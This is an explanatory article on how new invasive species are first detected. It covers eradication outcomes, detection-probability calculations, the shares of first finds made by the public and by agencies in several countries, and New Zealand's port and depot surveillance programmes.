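# How new invasive species are first detected: environmental DNA, sentinel sites, traps and public reports

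## First detection and how its probability is calculated

An invasive species is an animal, plant, fungus or microbe that people have carried, deliberately or by accident, into a region where it did not live before, and that does harm there. Most travel with trade, for example as insects in wooden pallets, fungi on live plants or larvae in ships' ballast water. Only a minority of arrivals cause significant harm. *Eradication and containment of non-native forest insects* (Liebhold and Kean, 2018) cites a figure of about 15% for the share of non-native forest insects established in the United States that cause reportable damage, but these include some of the most serious forest pests known. Governments try to keep invasive species out with quarantines and inspections. When one gets through, the next option is eradication, which means removing the whole population from the area. Its chance of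 success depends heavily on how early someone finds the species.

An incursion is the arrival of a species in a region where it was absent, before anyone knows whether it has settled permanently. The species is established once it sustains itself by breeding. First detection is the first confirmed record of the species in the region, which may come long after it arrives.

### From landing to delimitation

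The Asian longhorned beetle, whose larvae tunnel in the trunks of maples and other hardwoods, reached New York some years before anyone there knew of it, probably in wooden packing material. Most arrivals of this kind fail because the climate is wrong, there are no host trees, or the few individuals die out by chance. Small populations can also suffer from an Allee effect, in which growth slows as density falls, for instance because scattered insects fail to find mates. Where the effect is strong, a population below some threshold density tends to die out on its own.

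A population that gets past this stage breeds undetected, and this period is the longest part of the delay before detection. *Report on the methodology applied by EFSA to provide a quantitative assessment* (Baker, Gilioli and colleagues, 2019) describes how the European Food Safety Authority had small groups of specialists estimate the years between a pest's transfer to a suitable host plant and its first detection, given European countries' existing monitoring. The median estimate was 10.1 years for the Asian longhorned beetle, 10.6 for the emerald ash borer (another wood-boring beetle) and 16.5 for the Siberian moth. These are expert judgements, and they assume that the population starts growing at once.

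Physical evidence of such delays is rarer. *Historical ecology of a biological invasion* describes sediment cores from the northern Adriatic that contain remains of the clam *Anadara transversa* from the 1970s, about 25 years before its first detection. The clam was present during those years but had not yet become established, and people found it as soon as it did. Old specimens in collections show that other species also arrived earlier than first recorded, by 25 years for one fish and by 150 years for a brackish-water bivalve in Great Britain.

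A new invasive species is usually first noticed only after it causes visible damage. *Pest categorisation of Dendroctonus micans* explains that trees attacked by this bark beetle do not die until enough broods have built up, so by the time symptoms appear the population is already large and widespread. The Asian longhorned beetle was first detected in New York in 1996, when a Brooklyn resident noticed damage to street trees and reported it.

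That report was a separate step, and it could easily have failed. Brown, Pérez-Sierra and colleagues (2020), in *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health*, point out that an observer has to notice something wrong, know how to report it, and then do so. A specialist must then identify the organism. England has its first record of the oriental chestnut gall wasp because an amateur gall enthusiast sent samples to the official laboratory. Even a firm identification does not always lead to action. In the European Union, formal acknowledgement that a pest is present often comes several years after its detection, according to *Reducing the risk of invasive forest pests and pathogens*, and the pest can spread in the meantime.

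Delimitation, the last stage before full treatment, is a survey of how far the species has spread. For the longhorned beetle, crews search trunks for the holes that emerging adults leave, then remove or treat every host tree within a fixed distance of each find, 400 metres in some programmes. Any infested patch outside the surveyed boundary keeps growing and starts new ones. Chicago's campaign against the beetle ran from 1998 to 2008.

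Good traps make this stage more orderly. American agencies set about 100,000 pheromone traps a year for the spongy moth (formerly the gypsy moth) in regions it has not yet colonised. After a catch, they usually set more traps the following year to see whether the population has survived and how far it extends, and treat it in the third year if it is still there. No such network existed when an amateur naturalist brought the moth to the Boston area in 1868 or 1869. People in his neighbourhood noticed the first outbreak in 1880, and Massachusetts gave up trying to eradicate it in 1900.

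### Why the occupied area matters so much

Rejmánek and Pitcairn, in Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), analysed 53 weed infestations that California's agriculture department targeted for eradication between 1972 and 2000. An infestation counted as eradicated once crews had found no plants for three consecutive years.

| Gross area at the start (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under way | Mean work hours, eradicated | Mean work hours, still under way |
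|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | none | 42,751 |

At a rate of 96 dollars per work hour, which covers wages, transport, herbicide and equipment, a successful removal in the smallest class cost about 6,000 dollars. The four largest infestations had cost an average of about 4.1 million dollars each, and all four were still present. Those projects were still under way, and some may since have succeeded. In every class that had both finished and unfinished projects, the unfinished ones had taken more hours per infestation, so lack of work does not explain the pattern. Nor do differences in how hard species are to remove, because the trend also held within individual species.

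The table gives gross area, which is the whole area over which the weed is distributed. Crews must search all of it on every return visit. Net area is the ground they treat. The three successes with gross areas above 100 hectares all had net areas below one hectare, so weeds scattered thinly over a wide area can be removed if crews can find them.

Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested the same idea more widely, on 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases in 26 countries. They compared four possible explanations for success: how fast the authorities reacted, how far the infestation had spread, how much was known and planned beforehand, and whether the site was an island. Only the extent of the infestation had a clear effect. About 49% of all campaigns succeeded, but only 32% of those that covered a whole country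 (or, in North America, a whole state or province).

Reaction time showed no effect, even though agencies often stress speed, probably in part because of how it was measured. When the arrival date was unknown, reaction time was counted from the first record, so earlier years of undetected spread added to the infestation's extent but not to the reaction time. Also, 74% of the campaigns began within a year, which left few slow ones to compare. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, a second analysis by the same group, used a different statistical method and found that success was likely only when campaigns began within about four years of arrival or detection. The two results are consistent if delay reduces the chance of success mainly by letting the infested area grow.

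Being able to find the species matters throughout. In the eradication records that Liebhold and Kean summarise, campaigns against the spongy moth, which has a powerful trap lure, succeeded 109 times and failed 10 times. Campaigns against the emerald ash borer, which crews had to look for by eye, succeeded once and failed 26 times. The insects also differ in other ways, including the available treatments, so the lure cannot account for all of the difference in success.

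### Active and passive surveillance

Active surveillance is planned searching by an agency or its contractors, with known effort, such as the number and location of traps and how many weeks they were in place. Passive surveillance consists of finds reported by people who were not employed to search, such as residents, growers and hobbyists. *Public Contributions to Early Detection of New Invasive Pests* (2021) uses the term "independent" instead, because a farmer who checks a crop every morning is not passive. In its data, such finds account for about as many first detections in the United States as agency surveys do.

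An absence of detections is harder to interpret in public reports than in active surveys. People report from the times and places that suit them, so their reports are not a random sample, and a year without any may only mean that nobody looked. Active surveys have a known design, which varies with their purpose. Brown and colleagues note that detection surveys usually concentrate on the places of highest risk, whereas determining how far a pest has spread or how common it is generally requires a representative sample.

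Both kinds of surveillance produce false negatives and false positives. A false negative is a failure to find a species that is present, and a method's sensitivity is its probability of finding that species. A false positive is a result that indicates the species when no living individual is there. Environmental DNA is the genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil or air. *From eDNA to citizen science* (Larson, Graham and colleagues, 2020) attributes false negatives in environmental DNA tests to poor test design and to natural substances that block the laboratory reaction. False positives in these tests often come from contamination, and sometimes from DNA that currents or predators have carried in from elsewhere. A positive result from a highly sensitive method can still be unreliable, because its reliability also depends on the false positive rate and on how likely the species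 was to be there before the result was known.

### The cumulative formula

Suppose a species is present and one sample has probability p of finding it. The sample misses with probability 1 - p. If the samples are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, then n of them all miss with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

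1 - (1 - p)^n

With p = 0.05, ten samples give a 40% chance of detection. To reach 95%, the chance that every sample misses must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 samples. Reaching 99% takes 31 more. The required number is very sensitive to p. Reaching 95% takes only five samples when p is 0.5, but 299 when p is 0.01.

The value of p is the chance that a sampled spot holds the species multiplied by the chance that the method detects it there. If one tree in ten is infested and an inspector spots half of the infested trees, p is 0.05. Early in an incursion, the first factor is very small. If only one tree among 100,000 is infested, even a perfect inspector choosing trees at random would have to examine 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Agencies looking for new arrivals therefore search the most likely places first. For the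 same reason, a p measured in a dense, long-established population will be far too high for a new one.

When independent detection methods differ in sensitivity, the chance that they all miss an incursion is still the product of their individual chances of missing it. Suppose the background detection rate is 30%, meaning that an incursion has a 30% chance of being noticed in a given year without active surveillance, and a trap network has an independent 40% chance of detecting it. The combined chance of detection is 1 - (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. If the background rate were 80%, the same traps would raise the total only to 88%. A trap network therefore adds most where people are least likely to notice the pest otherwise.

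### What a clean survey shows

If a species is present at a density that gives p = 0.05, a survey of 59 samples has a 95% chance of detecting it. The probability that the species is absent after 59 clean samples also depends on how likely it was to be present before the survey, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If the chance of presence was 10%, the clean survey lowers it to about 0.5%. If it was 50%, as it might be at a marina next to a known infestation, the clean survey lowers it to just under 5%. Managers face the same problem after an eradication campaign, when they must decide when to stop searching. *Invasive species eradication* reviews the methods for estimating the probability of absence when surveys find nothing.

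p is often unknown. We can then solve the formula for the largest true rate of positives that would still leave a 5% chance of every sample being negative. This 95% upper limit is about 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to -3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 negative samples, the limit is about 1%.

In a city with 100,000 host trees, the 1% limit from 300 clean inspections of randomly chosen trees still allows for nearly 1,000 that would have tested positive. If inspectors overlook half of the infested trees they examine, the limit on infested trees doubles to about 2%. The limit applies only to the kind of place surveyed, so 300 clean traps at the docks don't set a limit for the suburbs.

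### Samples that fail together

These calculations assume that samples are independent, but field samples rarely are. For example, if a species lives around one berth in ten in a large port, and a water sample from an occupied berth has a 50% chance of detecting it, then p is 0.05 for a sample from a randomly chosen berth. Sixty samples from sixty randomly chosen berths have a 95% chance of detecting the species. Ten samples from each of six berths have a 47% chance. Sixty samples from a single berth have a 10% chance, because they can detect the species only if that berth is occupied. Laboratory costs are the same for all three designs, but the second is equivalent to about twelve independent samples and the third to about two.

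Samples taken at the same time, like those taken in the same place, can all miss a species for the same reason. Traps set in a week too cold for the insects to fly will all stay empty, however many there are. A laboratory fault can likewise spoil a whole batch of samples. If there is a 10% chance that something in a harbour's water blocks the DNA test altogether, no number of bottles from that harbour can raise the survey's sensitivity above 90%.

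The formula usually overstates a survey's chance of detecting the species, and a report of "300 negative samples" means little without the number of sites and dates. Spreading the same number of samples over more places and days recovers some of the lost detection probability but requires more travel. A control that checks each batch for blocked reactions addresses another part of the problem by showing which negative results to discard.

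## Who finds new invaders

Curious members of the public, rather than specialists, are often the first to detect non-native insects, according to Roe, Greenwood and Coyle (2024) in *Catching invasives with curiosity*. Their examples include the Asian longhorned beetle, the Jorō spider and the spotted lanternfly. A member of the public also found the first Asian giant hornet reported in the United States. In December 2019, a man in Washington State saw a huge dead insect on his front porch and told the authorities, who identified it. But all four animals are large or brightly coloured, which makes them easy to notice and remember. Case histories like these can't show what share of all first detections comes from the public, though a few studies have tried to measure it.

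### The American count

*Public Contributions to Early Detection of New Invasive Pests*, by Rebecca Epanchin-Niell and two colleagues at the research institute Resources for the Future, covers 169 first detections of plant pests in the United States from 2010 to 2018. No agency had kept records for this purpose, so the team searched the assessments that the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service prepares when a new pest is found or seems likely to arrive, looking for a sentence or two on how the species was detected.

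Government agencies made 32% to 56% of the detections. Independent sources, such as residents, farmers and nursery operators, made 27% to 60%. Researchers and extension staff, who advise growers and householders on pests, made 8% to 17%.

The ranges are wide because the assessments often left unclear who found the pest first. In *It Takes a Village*, a Resources for the Future podcast interview, Epanchin-Niell gives the example of an assessment that lists only Washington State as the source of a report. The state's agriculture department might have found the pest itself or followed up a call from someone who saw it in a garden.

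The lower ends of the ranges add up to 67%, so the source was uncertain for about a third of the detections. The range for independent sources is 33 percentage points wide, the same as the ranges for agencies (24 points) and for research and extension (9 points) combined. We would expect these widths if the uncertainty in every case was whether a private person had first alerted the official or adviser who made the record. These figures are too uncertain to show whether agencies or independent sources found more.

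Members of the public discovered at least 31% of the pests that were expected, according to the assessments, to cause major economic or environmental damage. Their finds included weeds, fungi and insects. The Wildlife Society's *American public helps detect invasive pests* reports that the public was the main source of detections on private land. Epanchin-Niell suggests that people notice changes in a garden they see every day, but could easily walk past a diseased tree in a forest.

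Independent sources also did about as well as agency surveys at finding pests that still had a narrow distribution, which suggests that they find pests about as early. Epanchin-Niell is cautious about this result because agencies are better equipped to work out how far a pest has spread, while a public find may come with little detail. A pest known from a single garden may already be common in places where nobody has looked.

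### Other countries, and what counts as a detection

The American study compares its result with three others. In Washington State, Looney and colleagues (2016) attributed 36% of new pest detections over 24 years to independent sources. Carnegie and Nahrung (2019), in *Post-Border Forest Biosecurity in Australia*, also reported 36%, but from only 34 forest pests over 20 years. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a long-run share anywhere from about 21% to 52%. They also found that detections by targeted surveillance had increased since 2010, so a 20-year average may not describe the present.

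New Zealand's figure is much higher. In a single year, the general public reported 63% of investigated detections and industry reported another 10% (Bleach 2018, *Plant health surveillance & incursion investigation annual report*, cited in the American study). New Zealand law requires residents to report new pests, and children learn about invasive species at school, so Epanchin-Niell finds the gap between the two countries unsurprising.

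Part of the gap may come from what each study counted. Froud and Bullians (2010), in *Investigation of biosecurity risk organisms for the plant and environment domains*, followed reports to New Zealand's pest hotline through each stage of assessment. The hotline took 26,289 calls in 2008 and 2009, of which 7,350 went on to specialists in plant health and the environment. The specialists dismissed 6,197 at once and investigated the other 1,153.

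| Who made the report | Cases investigated | New or unwanted organism confirmed | Risk remained after investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 805 (70%) | 205 (45%) | 11 (19%) |
| Biosecurity staff and contractors | 194 (17%) | 130 (29%) | 20 (35%) |
| Scientists | 133 (12%) | 103 (23%) | 21 (37%) |
| Industry | 21 (2%) | 15 (3%) | 5 (9%) |
| Total | 1,153 | 453 | 57 |

The public accounted for 70% of the investigations, 45% of the confirmed organisms and 19% of the cases where a risk remained. The 63% in the later report is a share of "investigated detections", so it may correspond to the first column. The public and industry together accounted for 49% of confirmed organisms in 2008 and 2009, well within the American range of 27% to 60%, so the two countries may differ less than the published shares suggest.

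The 19% also understates the public's contribution to early detection, because the last column leaves out every problem that investigators solved on the spot. In 255 cases that began with a member of the public, investigators dealt with the immediate risk before the organism could establish, typically by treating imported goods that carried a stray insect or by poisoning a single ant nest.

The authorities took no action on 25 of the 57 remaining cases, almost always because the organism was already very widespread. Scientists had reported 13 of those 25, biosecurity staff 9 and industry 3. All 11 cases reported by the public led to urgent measures or a full response. Eleven cases is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the specialists' larger share included many species found too late to remove. Many of the confirmed "new" organisms had lived in New Zealand for a long time before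 anyone identified them.

Most public reports do not turn up a new species. New Zealand's national plant health laboratory handled about 2,200 notifications in the year to June 2024. Suspected brown marmorated stink bugs made up 32% of them, and most of the others were native or established organisms, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Plant Health and Environment Laboratory annual report*. The country's active surveillance programme, which searches high-risk sites, found 32 organisms new to New Zealand in 2024/25, according to *Site surveillance results are in* (2026) by KVH, the kiwifruit growers' biosecurity body.

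### Barrow Island

National counts include many kinds of observers, most of them untrained, but nearly everyone on Barrow Island, off north-western Australia, had training. The island is a 235-square-kilometre nature reserve with mammals that are extinct or threatened on the mainland. The Western Australian government let the Gorgon project build a liquefied natural gas plant there on condition that it introduced no non-native species. *Zero-tolerance biosecurity protects high-conservation-value island nature reserve* (Scott, McKirdy and colleagues, 2017) describes the first six years, from September 2009 to September 2015. Its co-authors include staff of Chevron, the plant's operator.

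During that time the project brought in 12.2 million tonnes of freight and flew in nearly 694,000 passengers. It trained more than 53,000 workers to watch for foreign organisms. Crews cleaned or treated every item of cargo, inspected it before it left for the island and checked it again on arrival. Inspections took almost 1.5 million hours. By comparison, Scott and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States inspects about 2% of incoming international cargo.

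Inspectors and workers recorded organisms 7,136 times at the island's border or beyond it. Almost two-thirds of these records were false positives by the study's definition, which is broader than usual and includes dead or unviable organisms and species native to the island. Native animals and seeds had got into the cargo before its final inspection, and a few organisms had arrived naturally by wind or sea. Biologists could recognise the native species because earlier surveys had catalogued the island's plants and animals unusually well. In a less studied place, many native species would have looked like new arrivals.

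Non-native species were detected 1,411 times at the border and 141 times beyond it. Most inspections found nothing, and most of the border finds were single organisms, but 19 involved a hundred or more organisms. A Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, fitted these data very poorly. The average number of organisms per shipment would therefore be a poor guide to risk, because much of the danger came from rare, heavily contaminated shipments.

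Only the 141 finds beyond the border are comparable to first detections elsewhere. The workforce made 59% of these finds (about 83), while 29% came from structured biological surveys and 12% from unstructured surveys.

The workers' finds all came from the land where the project built and housed people, while the structured surveys mostly covered the natural habitat next to it. About half of the finds were associated with the movement of people to the island, and the most common organisms, such as cockroaches, turned up on project land. Workers were therefore where arrivals were most likely, so their 59% doesn't show that construction workers are better than biologists at spotting foreign insects. The structured surveys also had to provide evidence of absence when they found nothing, so their designers aimed for at least an 80% chance of detecting a species that was present.

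Scott and colleagues give an average of 1,043 inspection hours per detection at the border and 10,442 hours per detection beyond it. They divided the same total of 1.5 million hours in both cases, so neither average shows how long one activity took to find a species. Surveillance on the island itself took more than 140,000 person-hours a year, or roughly 6,000 hours for each of the 141 detections.

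Except for plants, inspectors' finds at the border were a poor guide to what later appeared on the island. Only three species were among the most common finds both at the border and on the island. More than 30 specialists had helped to plan the system over five years, but they still underestimated geckos. The planners had feared black rats, which were abundant at the ports and supply bases, but none arrived. Scott and colleagues credit the barriers built specifically against them. A weak match between border and island finds is to be expected if inspectors remove the species they are good at seeing, because those that get through are disproportionately the ones they miss. An agency that chose its survey targets only from its border records could overlook these species.

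By the time of publication, nobody had found a non-native species established on the island since the project began. There was no similar island without the programme for comparison, so it isn't possible to tell how much cleaning, inspection and the workforce each contributed. The workforce result may also apply less well in an ordinary town, where residents have no compulsory training and no employer who expects them to report a strange beetle.

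### Nature-recording platforms in Europe

Hobbyists upload huge numbers of wildlife sightings to platforms such as iNaturalist and eBird, mostly without thinking about invasive species. González-Moreno, Anđelković and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen science platforms can effectively support early detection of invasive alien species*, checked whether such sightings came before the official first records. They collected 1,981 of these official records from 2010 to 2021, each for one species in one European country. They searched about 220 million sightings from 22 citizen science datasets for the earliest sighting of the same species in the same country, and found a match for 687 of the records.

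The platform sighting came in an earlier year than the official record in 18% of the 687 cases, in the same year in 31% and in a later year in 50%. The abstract combines the first two groups and reports that platforms were at least as early as official sources in half of the cases. But the same-year cases are ambiguous, because the platform sighting may have become the official record, news of an official find may have prompted hobbyists to look for the species, or the two finds may have been independent.

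The shares fall further if the 1,294 official records without a matching sighting are included, with platforms earlier for about 6% of all 1,981 records and as early or earlier for about 17%. This calculation somewhat understates the platforms' role, because the study began with official records and so left out any species that only hobbyists had noticed. Another limitation is that 338 of the 687 matched cases came from Belgium.

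Hobbyist platforms did relatively well with vertebrates and with species that hobbyists had already recorded in a neighbouring country. Official sources were relatively quick with species on, or under consideration for, the European Union's list of priority invaders, as one would expect if governments were looking for them. However, that group had only 21 records, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once González-Moreno and colleagues excluded Belgium. The number of platform records in a country had no clear effect on how early its hobbyists reported new species. More recording may not help much if few hobbyists would recognise a new species.

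### Mosquito Alert in Spain

Mosquito Alert, launched in Spain in 2014, asks the public to look for particular species. Participants photograph a mosquito with a phone app, and entomologists check the picture. Its main target has been the Asian tiger mosquito, which can carry dengue. Specialists had first detected that species in Spain in 2004, so the project's counts of municipalities where the mosquito is newly found measure its spread within the country, not its first arrival.

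*Citizen science provides a reliable and scalable tool to track disease-carrying mosquitoes* (Palmer, Oltra and colleagues, 2017) compared the app with ovitraps, small containers of water in which mosquitoes lay eggs. Specialists ran more than 1,500 of these traps in 2014 and 2015 and checked them about every two weeks. The mosquito was found in 274 new municipalities during those years. The app alone found it in 108 of them (39%) and the traps alone in 99 (36%). The study credited both methods for the other 67, but in at least 11 municipalities officials had set the traps because of a report through the app.

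The app detected mosquitoes farther from the known infested area than the traps did. The median distance from that area was at least 17 kilometres for municipalities that only the app detected, and zero for those that only the traps detected, because most of these bordered it. This is partly because specialists usually set traps in or next to the infested area, while people carry phones everywhere. Distant detections matter because a mosquito that travels by car or lorry can start a new colony far ahead of the main population.

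Palmer and colleagues also estimated the app's sensitivity by comparing its reports with trap results from the same places. In 2015 the traps caught the mosquito in 112 municipalities, and the app had a valid report from 53 of them, or 47%. Of 125 municipalities where the traps caught nothing, only four had a valid report. The reports from those four could be errors, or the traps could have missed the mosquito there.

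Eritja, Sanpera-Calbet and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to the end of 2024 in *Integrating Citizen Science and Field Sampling into Next-Generation Early-Warning Systems*. Over the app's first decade, the tiger mosquito was found in 1,363 new municipalities. Field sampling found it first in 930, the app found it first in 335 (25%), and both found it in the same year in 98. The "one-third" given in the summary as the public's contribution includes these joint finds.

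Regional governments expanded their own surveys during the decade, and the two studies sorted joint finds differently, so the drop from 39% to 25% doesn't necessarily mean that the public became less observant. Official lists later included 151 of the app's 335 municipalities, after an average delay of 2.2 years, but 77 still rest on a single report that no field team is known to have confirmed. Without those 77, the app's share would be 20%.

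Some Spanish regions run no active surveys for the mosquito. In Castile-La Mancha, reports through the app were the first records in 14 of the 15 municipalities where the mosquito is known to occur. This high share reflects the lack of other surveillance there more than the app's effectiveness.

A Mosquito Alert participant also made Spain's first detection of another invasive mosquito, *Aedes japonicus*, in the northern region of Asturias in June 2018. Nobody had been looking for it, because the nearest known population was more than a thousand kilometres away in north-eastern France. The project then notified all its users in northern Spain, and their reports helped field teams map how far the mosquito had spread. The detection was probably not early, because conversations with residents suggested that the mosquito had been there since about 2015.

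### Shares of finds and chances of detection

A source's share of first detections doesn't measure how well it detects new species, because the share also depends on how many species arrive where the source can find them. Suppose 100 species arrive in a country, 20 of them near ports where an agency has set traps. The traps catch 80% of those, or 16. The public finds 30% of the 80 species that arrive elsewhere, or 24, and nobody finds the other 60. The public then has 60% of the first detections, although its chance of finding a species is less than half that of the traps.

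Now suppose the agency extends its traps to cover 40 of the arrivals and catches 32. The public still finds 30% of the other 60, or 18. Its share of detections falls from 60% to 36%, even though people observe and report as well as before. Two countries could differ by this much because one sets more traps.

Actual counts of finds also vary with search effort. According to Froud and Bullians, the number of investigated reports from scientists in New Zealand varied between 41 and 76 a year from 2006 to 2009, largely because research surveys ended at different times. On Barrow Island, finds beyond the border rose slightly in months with more inspection hours. Effort by inspectors and traps is easy to record, but effort by the public is not. Palmer and colleagues tried to estimate public effort by modelling how likely each participant was to send a report. Half of the participants were active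 for 12 days or less, so the number of registered users would have greatly overstated how many people were looking.

All of these counts also leave out incursions that nobody found. They therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous species, such as hornets, relative to microscopic fungi or insects that live inside wood. A soil fungus that both residents and agencies miss doesn't change either group's share of detections, so a country can have a high share of public detections while missing most of what arrives.

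A count of first finders also doesn't show what would have happened without them. An agency trap might have caught the same beetle a week after a resident reported it, or nobody might have noticed it for ten years. The Spanish data offer some evidence, because Eritja and colleagues recorded later finds as well as first ones. By the end of 2024, app users had reported the mosquito in only 331 of the 930 municipalities where field sampling had found it first. Each method therefore found the mosquito in many places where the other had not, although some municipalities' first finds were too recent to leave much time for a second.

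The findings are also hard to compare because their categories differ. The American study groups farmers and nursery operators with residents, whereas New Zealand counts industry separately. Finds by Barrow Island's workers count as passive surveillance, although those workers had more training than most volunteers. The American data cover only plant pests that prompted a federal assessment, while New Zealand's hotline data include ants and other environmental pests. A "first" detection can mean anything from a species new to a country to a mosquito new to a municipality.

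Better records would remove some of these problems. Epanchin-Niell has asked the US Department of Agriculture to collect more detail on how each new pest was first detected. That detail would narrow the American ranges, but measuring how well each source performs would also require records of where people looked and found nothing.

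## Surveys at ports and other places of arrival

Planned surveys provide records that public reports lack, including where people searched and found nothing. No agency can search a whole country this way, so most of the effort goes to the ports, marinas, airports and container depots where new species are most likely to arrive. New Zealand runs one national survey programme in its harbours and another among the trees around its ports and depots.

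### Choosing the sites

Planners start with the pathways by which organisms enter the country and work out where each one ends.

| Pathway | What it can carry | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Ballast water | Larvae and plankton that a ship pumps aboard in one port and discharges in another | Harbours where ships discharge ballast |
| Hull fouling | Animals and seaweeds growing on hulls and in intake pipes | Wharves, pontoons, moorings |
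| Containers | Insects, seeds and soil in or on the cargo, packing and container | Trees around the depots where importers unpack |
| Live plants | Fungi, viruses and insects in or on the plant | Quarantine greenhouses, nurseries |
| Travellers | Soil on shoes, insects and fungi in tents | Airports, first-night campsites, popular walks |

Marine species arrive mainly on vessel hulls. Scoop's *Cruise Ships To NZ Cleaner Over The Past Summer Season* cites an official estimate of about 90% for marine pests reaching New Zealand. New Zealand keeps the riskiest live plants in quarantine greenhouses until they pass tests. The Ministry for Primary Industries handled 80 imported cultivars this way in 2023/24.

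Before 2000, importers usually unpacked containers at the port. Stevens, Bulman and Dyck (2011), in the magazine *Surveillance*, explain that most containers now leave the port within 48 hours of unloading and go to one of about 6,000 registered facilities around the country. An insect in the cargo may therefore first reach the open air at a warehouse far inland.

The next step is to give each pathway a weight. Gould's ministry slides, *MPI Surveillance and Incursion Investigation*, describe how staff map the delivery points for risky goods and assign "risk units" to each area. The weights come partly from surveys of what border inspection misses. For example, in 2024/25 officials rechecked 13,316 air passengers who had already passed through airport screening. The ministry's newsletter *The Border Space* (2025) reports that 98.94% met the requirements. The other 1.06% would amount to 10,600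 people in every million arrivals.

Traffic alone is a poor measure of risk, because an arriving organism also needs somewhere to live. Suppose one port receives 100 ships a month and another receives 40. An organism that drops off a ship finds suitable habitat 10% of the time at the first port and 50% of the time at the second. If the ships are equally contaminated, the quieter port has twice the risk (40 × 0.5 = 20, against 100 × 0.1 = 10). New Zealand's survey for saltmarsh mosquitoes uses a similar calculation, in which an algorithm sets the search hours at each site from the size and suitability of the habitat, the climate, and the distance to ports and towns, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Atlas of Biosecurity Surveillance*. Inspectors looking for tree-feeding insects also visit botanical gardens near the depots, because an insect that feeds on only a few kinds of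 tree may have to travel to find one.

The list of survey sites needs revising as shipping changes. The Ministry for the Environment's *Updating marine non-indigenous species indicators* describes how analysts built models from records of ballast discharge and hull fouling in the 2000s, then applied those models to the ships that arrived in 2015–17. Napier had high estimated exposure from both pathways but was not in the marine programme until November 2021, when it became the twelfth location.

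Survey teams visit each of the twelve sites twice a year, in winter and summer. Auckland gets double the usual effort because so many international vessels arrive there. The land programme runs from September to May, when new organisms are more likely to be growing and spreading.

### A harbour survey, step by step

Divers, boat skippers, scientists and technicians take three or four days to survey Port Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, according to Scoop's *Marine Biosecurity Watch At Port Taranaki*. Planners use environmental models beforehand to choose sampling sites in habitats that suit the target species. The programme samples about 6,000 sites a year, or roughly 250 per visit at most ports and 500 in Auckland.

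The team sets box traps for crabs, along with "crab condos", artificial shelters that crabs move into. Divers search underwater structures and the seabed. A boat tows a benthic sled, a frame with a net that collects animals from the surface of the seabed, and other staff search the shoreline. Each method covers places or animals that the others miss. A diver will probably overlook a small clam in mud, and a sled can't sample a vertical wharf pile. According to the Marine Biosecurity Porthole's *National Marine High Risk Site Surveillance*, the methods are all fairly quick because the designers wanted to take as many samples as possible.

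Surveys elsewhere often add settlement panels. These are plates, usually made of PVC, that hang in the water while larvae settle and grow on them. *Dropping plates to pick up aliens* describes a trial in South African marinas in which both open and caged plates stayed in the water for 16 weeks. Surveyors can also scrape organisms off pontoons or tow fine nets to catch drifting larvae.

The New Zealand teams know the local native and introduced species, and they sort specimens in the field, sending specialists only those that look suspect. Each survey in 2012–13 produced between 0 and 16 specimens for the specialists, with a total of 85 for the year, or about one for every 70 sites (Morrisey, Seaward and Inglis, *Marine High Risk Site Surveillance*, 2013). Sorting in the field saves a great deal of laboratory time, but a new species that closely resembles a familiar one may never reach the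 laboratory.

Taxonomists at the Marine Invasives Taxonomic Service then identify the specimens, using DNA where appearance isn't enough, as with damaged or immature animals. *Marine High Risk Site Surveillance Programme* (Woods, Seaward and Inglis, 2016) states that the ministry learned of notable finds either when they were collected or once their identity was certain. The ministry informs the regional council, Māori partners and industry. The full data take longer to publish. Results from the winter 2024 round went online in October 2025, along with those from the following summer (Marine Biosecurity Porthole, 2025).

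The programme has completed 42 rounds since 2002. Boating NZ's *Synergy protects our seas*, a reprinted editorial by three marine surveillance workers, reports 24 species new to New Zealand and 268 extensions of the known range of species already there. If every round had covered about 3,000 sites, as recent ones have, that would be one new species for roughly every 5,000 sites. Many surveys find no species new to the country. Port Taranaki's *Marine High Risk Site Surveillance Programme* reports none from either of the port's two surveys in 2023. None of the programme's five main targets (a sea star, two crabs, a clam and a seaweed) is known to have been found living in New Zealand.

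A species found in a port cannot always be removed. The Mediterranean fanworm, which crowds out native filter feeders, was first found in New Zealand's Lyttelton Harbour in 2008, and divers began an eradication programme. Two years later it was also established in Auckland's Waitematā Harbour, and officials judged it too widespread to eradicate, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2024). Surveillance is still useful in places the worm has not yet colonised, where crews remove small populations as they appear. After the worm was found on two vessels in Coromandel Harbour in 2013, surveyors used a model of the currents to focus their search where larvae were most likely to have settled.

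### Inspecting trees near ports and depots

New Zealand's land programme began in 2005. Inspectors walk fixed strips called transects, most 50 to 100 metres long, and examine every tree and shrub for insects and signs of disease. According to the ministry's atlas, they carry out about 7,000 transect inspections and examine nearly 250,000 plants a year, or about 35 plants per inspection. They also look over the vegetation between transects and have some time left to follow up information from local people.

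Stevens, Bulman and Dyck describe estimates of the chance that a transect crosses a 20-hectare infestation in a 100-hectare site, and the chance that an inspector then notices the pest. These estimates are too optimistic for a recent arrival because they assume that a fifth of the site is already infested.

Concentrating surveys on places of arrival seems worthwhile. Gould cites a count of first detections of forest pests from 2003 to 2007, in which high-risk site and special surveys made 14 and surveys inside forests made two. People had searched more intensively near the ports, but probably not at seven times the cost. In the mid-2010s, the high-risk site programme had a budget of NZ$1.1 million a year, and forest owners spent NZ$830,000 on surveys of their plantations.

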